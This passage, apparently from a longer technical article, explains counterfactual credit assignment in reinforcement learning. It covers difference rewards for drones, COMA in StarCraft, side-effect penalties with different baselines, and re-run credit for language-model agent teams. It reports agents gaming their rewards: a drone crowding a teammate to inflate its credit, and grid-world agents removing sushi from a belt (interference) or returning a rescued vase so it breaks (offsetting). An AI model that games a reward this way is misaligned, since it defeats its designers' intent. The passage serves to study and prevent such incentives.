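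Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with simulated drones that had to keep two intruders in view. Drones trained on the difference reward learned faster and ended up performing better than drones trained on the team's score, and the advantage was clearer with four drones than with two. The drones reached about 90% of the best possible score, which would have required knowing the intruders' paths in advance.

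Neither study re-ran its simulation without the agent. The drone program recounts the detections without one drone's sensor. Wolpert and colleagues describe their own subtraction as purely fictional, because the resulting sequence of events need not be possible. Skipping the re-run saves compute, but it misses an agent's influence on its teammates. In principle, a drone could crowd a teammate away from a target and watch the target in its place. The team's score would be unchanged, but the recount without the drone would be lower, so the drone's reward would go up. This is another way of spoiling the baseline. The theory prevents it by also removing everything that the agent affects. That is easy in the bar problem, where agents hardly influence one another, and harder in a team that works closely together.

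### COMA: the same comparison in the policy update

Many environments offer no simple recount. A designer could simulate each agent's absence, but this takes an extra simulation per agent, and it may be unclear what the default action should be. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both problems with a method called COMA. It trains a critic to predict the team's return Q from the state s and the actions u of all the agents. The advantage of agent i is then

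Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(a) Q(s, u with i's action replaced by a)

The sum runs over every action a that the agent could have taken, weighted by how often its policy πᵢ would take it. The other agents' actions stay fixed.

Suppose an agent attacks 70% of the time and retreats 30%, and the critic predicts a team return of 10 if it attacks and 5 if it retreats. The baseline is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, so attacking has an advantage of +1.5 and retreating −3.5. If a teammate's move adds 20 to both predictions, it also adds 20 to the baseline, and the agent gets no credit for it. If the baseline were an ordinary state value, which also averages over the teammates' actions, the agent would get credit for part of the 20.

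The subtracted sum doesn't depend on the action the agent takes, so, like other such baselines, it doesn't change the goal, which is still the team's absolute reward. This avoids a problem with an older reward of the same form, which *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls the aristocrat utility. The aristocrat utility compares an action with the agent's average action, so it changes whenever the policy changes, and the agent's goal then depends on its own behaviour.

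Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit sees only its surroundings. The table gives the percentage of battles won by each method, including a simple hand-written rule and a version of COMA that differs only in using the state value as its baseline.

| Units on each side | COMA | State value as baseline | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
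| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 63 |

The counterfactual baseline did better in all four scenarios, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all but the wraith scenario. In the mixed battle, the hand-written rule beat both learned methods.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers also use counterfactuals to stop an agent from changing things that have nothing to do with its task, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. They subtract a penalty from the task's reward:

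total reward = task reward − β × (difference between the current state and a baseline state)

β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this kind of baseline measures the agent's impact instead of its performance, so the agent gains by staying close to the baseline.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The paper's main measure of difference from a baseline is relative reachability, which is how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, averaged over all possible states.

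The researchers used small grid worlds that expose bad incentives. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. An agent penalized for every departure from that state therefore has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt, which the researchers call interference. With either of the other baselines, the customer eats the sushi in the counterfactual too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

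In the second world, a vase is about to fall off the belt and break, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. If the agent had never acted, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect at every later step. Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step and 15 steps remain. The agent ends with 35 points if it keeps the vase safe, but 47 if it puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks three steps later. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting. The pause baseline avoids it because it penalizes the agent for removing the vase only in the step when the removal happens.

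The table shows what agents learned when the penalty used relative reachability with discounting.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Keeps the vase safe |
| Agent never acted | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back to break |
| Agent paused for one step | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. The agents in the failing cells scored 0, so the penalties caused the behaviour they were meant to prevent. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, found the same two failures.

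A good baseline does not make up for a poor measure of difference. In a third environment, the agent has to move a box and can push it either aside or into a corner, where it stays stuck. When the measure covered only how hard it was to return to the baseline, agents pushed the box into the corner with all three baselines, because neither push was fully reversible. Relative reachability led them to push the box aside with all three.

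### Effects that arrive later

The pause baseline, however, can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and would break even if the agent paused. The usual remedy is to simulate inaction from both the current state and the baseline state, then compare what happens later. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it lets go.

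This still gives the agent no reason to prevent a delayed effect of its actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what would happen anyway, so closing the door earns no reward. The paper therefore recommends comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

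So the agent should undo its effect on the door but not on the vase on the belt. In a blog post from the same year, which Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, Krakovna suggests leaving this distinction to the task's reward. The belt task rewards the agent for lifting the vase but doesn't penalise it for putting the vase back, much as the bicycle's reward didn't penalise riding away from the goal. If the agent instead earns an absolute reward at each step that the vase is safe, putting it back loses future reward, and the baseline in which the agent never acted becomes usable again.

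The 2020 paper also tested a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. On its own, this reward made agents grab the sushi once per episode, because some future tasks might involve sushi. Agents never grabbed it when the reward used a baseline of doing nothing, counting only tasks that would also have been achievable had the agent not acted. With a neural network estimating the reward, agents grabbed the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it, and the number of side effects in the other test worlds did not change. The proof that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere covers only worlds without chance events.

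"Doing nothing" can also be a bad default. In the 2018 paper's example, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so spilling coffee incurs no penalty compared with that outcome. Following the road would be a better default, but the designer would then have to define a default for each task. Recent work mostly doesn't revisit this choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the pause baseline, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, with guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits.

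### What a counterfactual costs

Estimating what would have happened anyway takes money or computation. Medical trials use a control group. The 2018 grid-world experiments used a perfect simulator, and COMA uses a learned critic because StarCraft cannot be rewound. Even the simple comparison of language models with and without a workflow needed eight extra runs per task.

An error in the estimate changes the reward by the same amount. If a model predicts that the patient from the first example would reach only 60 untreated, the harmful treatment earns +5 instead of −5. The error would cancel in a choice between two treatments for that patient, since both rewards would rise by 10 points, but it would distort the choice between treating and doing nothing, or between patients. A clinic that maximised this reward would favour patients whose untreated outcomes the model underestimated.

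With language-model agents, it is easier to check what would have happened otherwise, because a program can often restore the text of a session and run it again. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that pass messages to one another. The method goes back to one message, substitutes several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish from each. In a two-agent team, a ranking based on four continuations per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 new continuations. A critic trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other.

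Removing an agent is a less useful way to estimate its contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards an agent with the team's result minus the result without that agent, but this doesn't work for the agent that writes the final answer, because removing it leaves no answer. Chen and colleagues add that deleting a message changes what the other agents read, often to something they would never normally see. More re-runs don't remove the resulting error. The error shifts the credit of every alternative to a given message by the same amount, so it distorts comparisons between agents but doesn't change how the alternatives rank.

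A two-agent team that Chen and colleagues trained with their re-run credit solved 82.8% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% for a team in which every message got the same credit. Re-runs are less informative in long chains. At the first message of a ten-agent chain, the rankings of alternative messages from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.01, because the choice of message barely affected the result.

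Luck is another source of error. Suppose one search query leads to a right answer 55% of the time and another 45%. With one independent run of each, the results differ about half the time, and in 40% of those cases the worse query wins. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) gives both runs the same random numbers after the query. In the ideal case, any random numbers that let the worse query succeed also let the better one succeed, so the results differ only 10% of the time and always in favor of the better query. The average difference is 10 percentage points with either method.

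In experiments, using the same randomness in both runs cut the proportion of decisions that received credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. A 3-billion-parameter search agent trained this way averaged 42.7% on seven question-answering tests, using 1.7 times as many generated tokens as ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO averaged 37.4%, or 38.1% with twice its usual number of tokens. If the two runs diverge, the credit becomes noisier but stays correct on average.

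All of this assumes the program can restore everything that matters. Surio and colleagues used a fixed collection of documents and a fixed grader. But if an agent has already sent an email or placed an order, restoring the text of its session does not undo the email or the order. Some methods then use a language model to predict how the alternative would have gone. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends labelling these results as proxy estimates unless someone has checked them against real re-runs.
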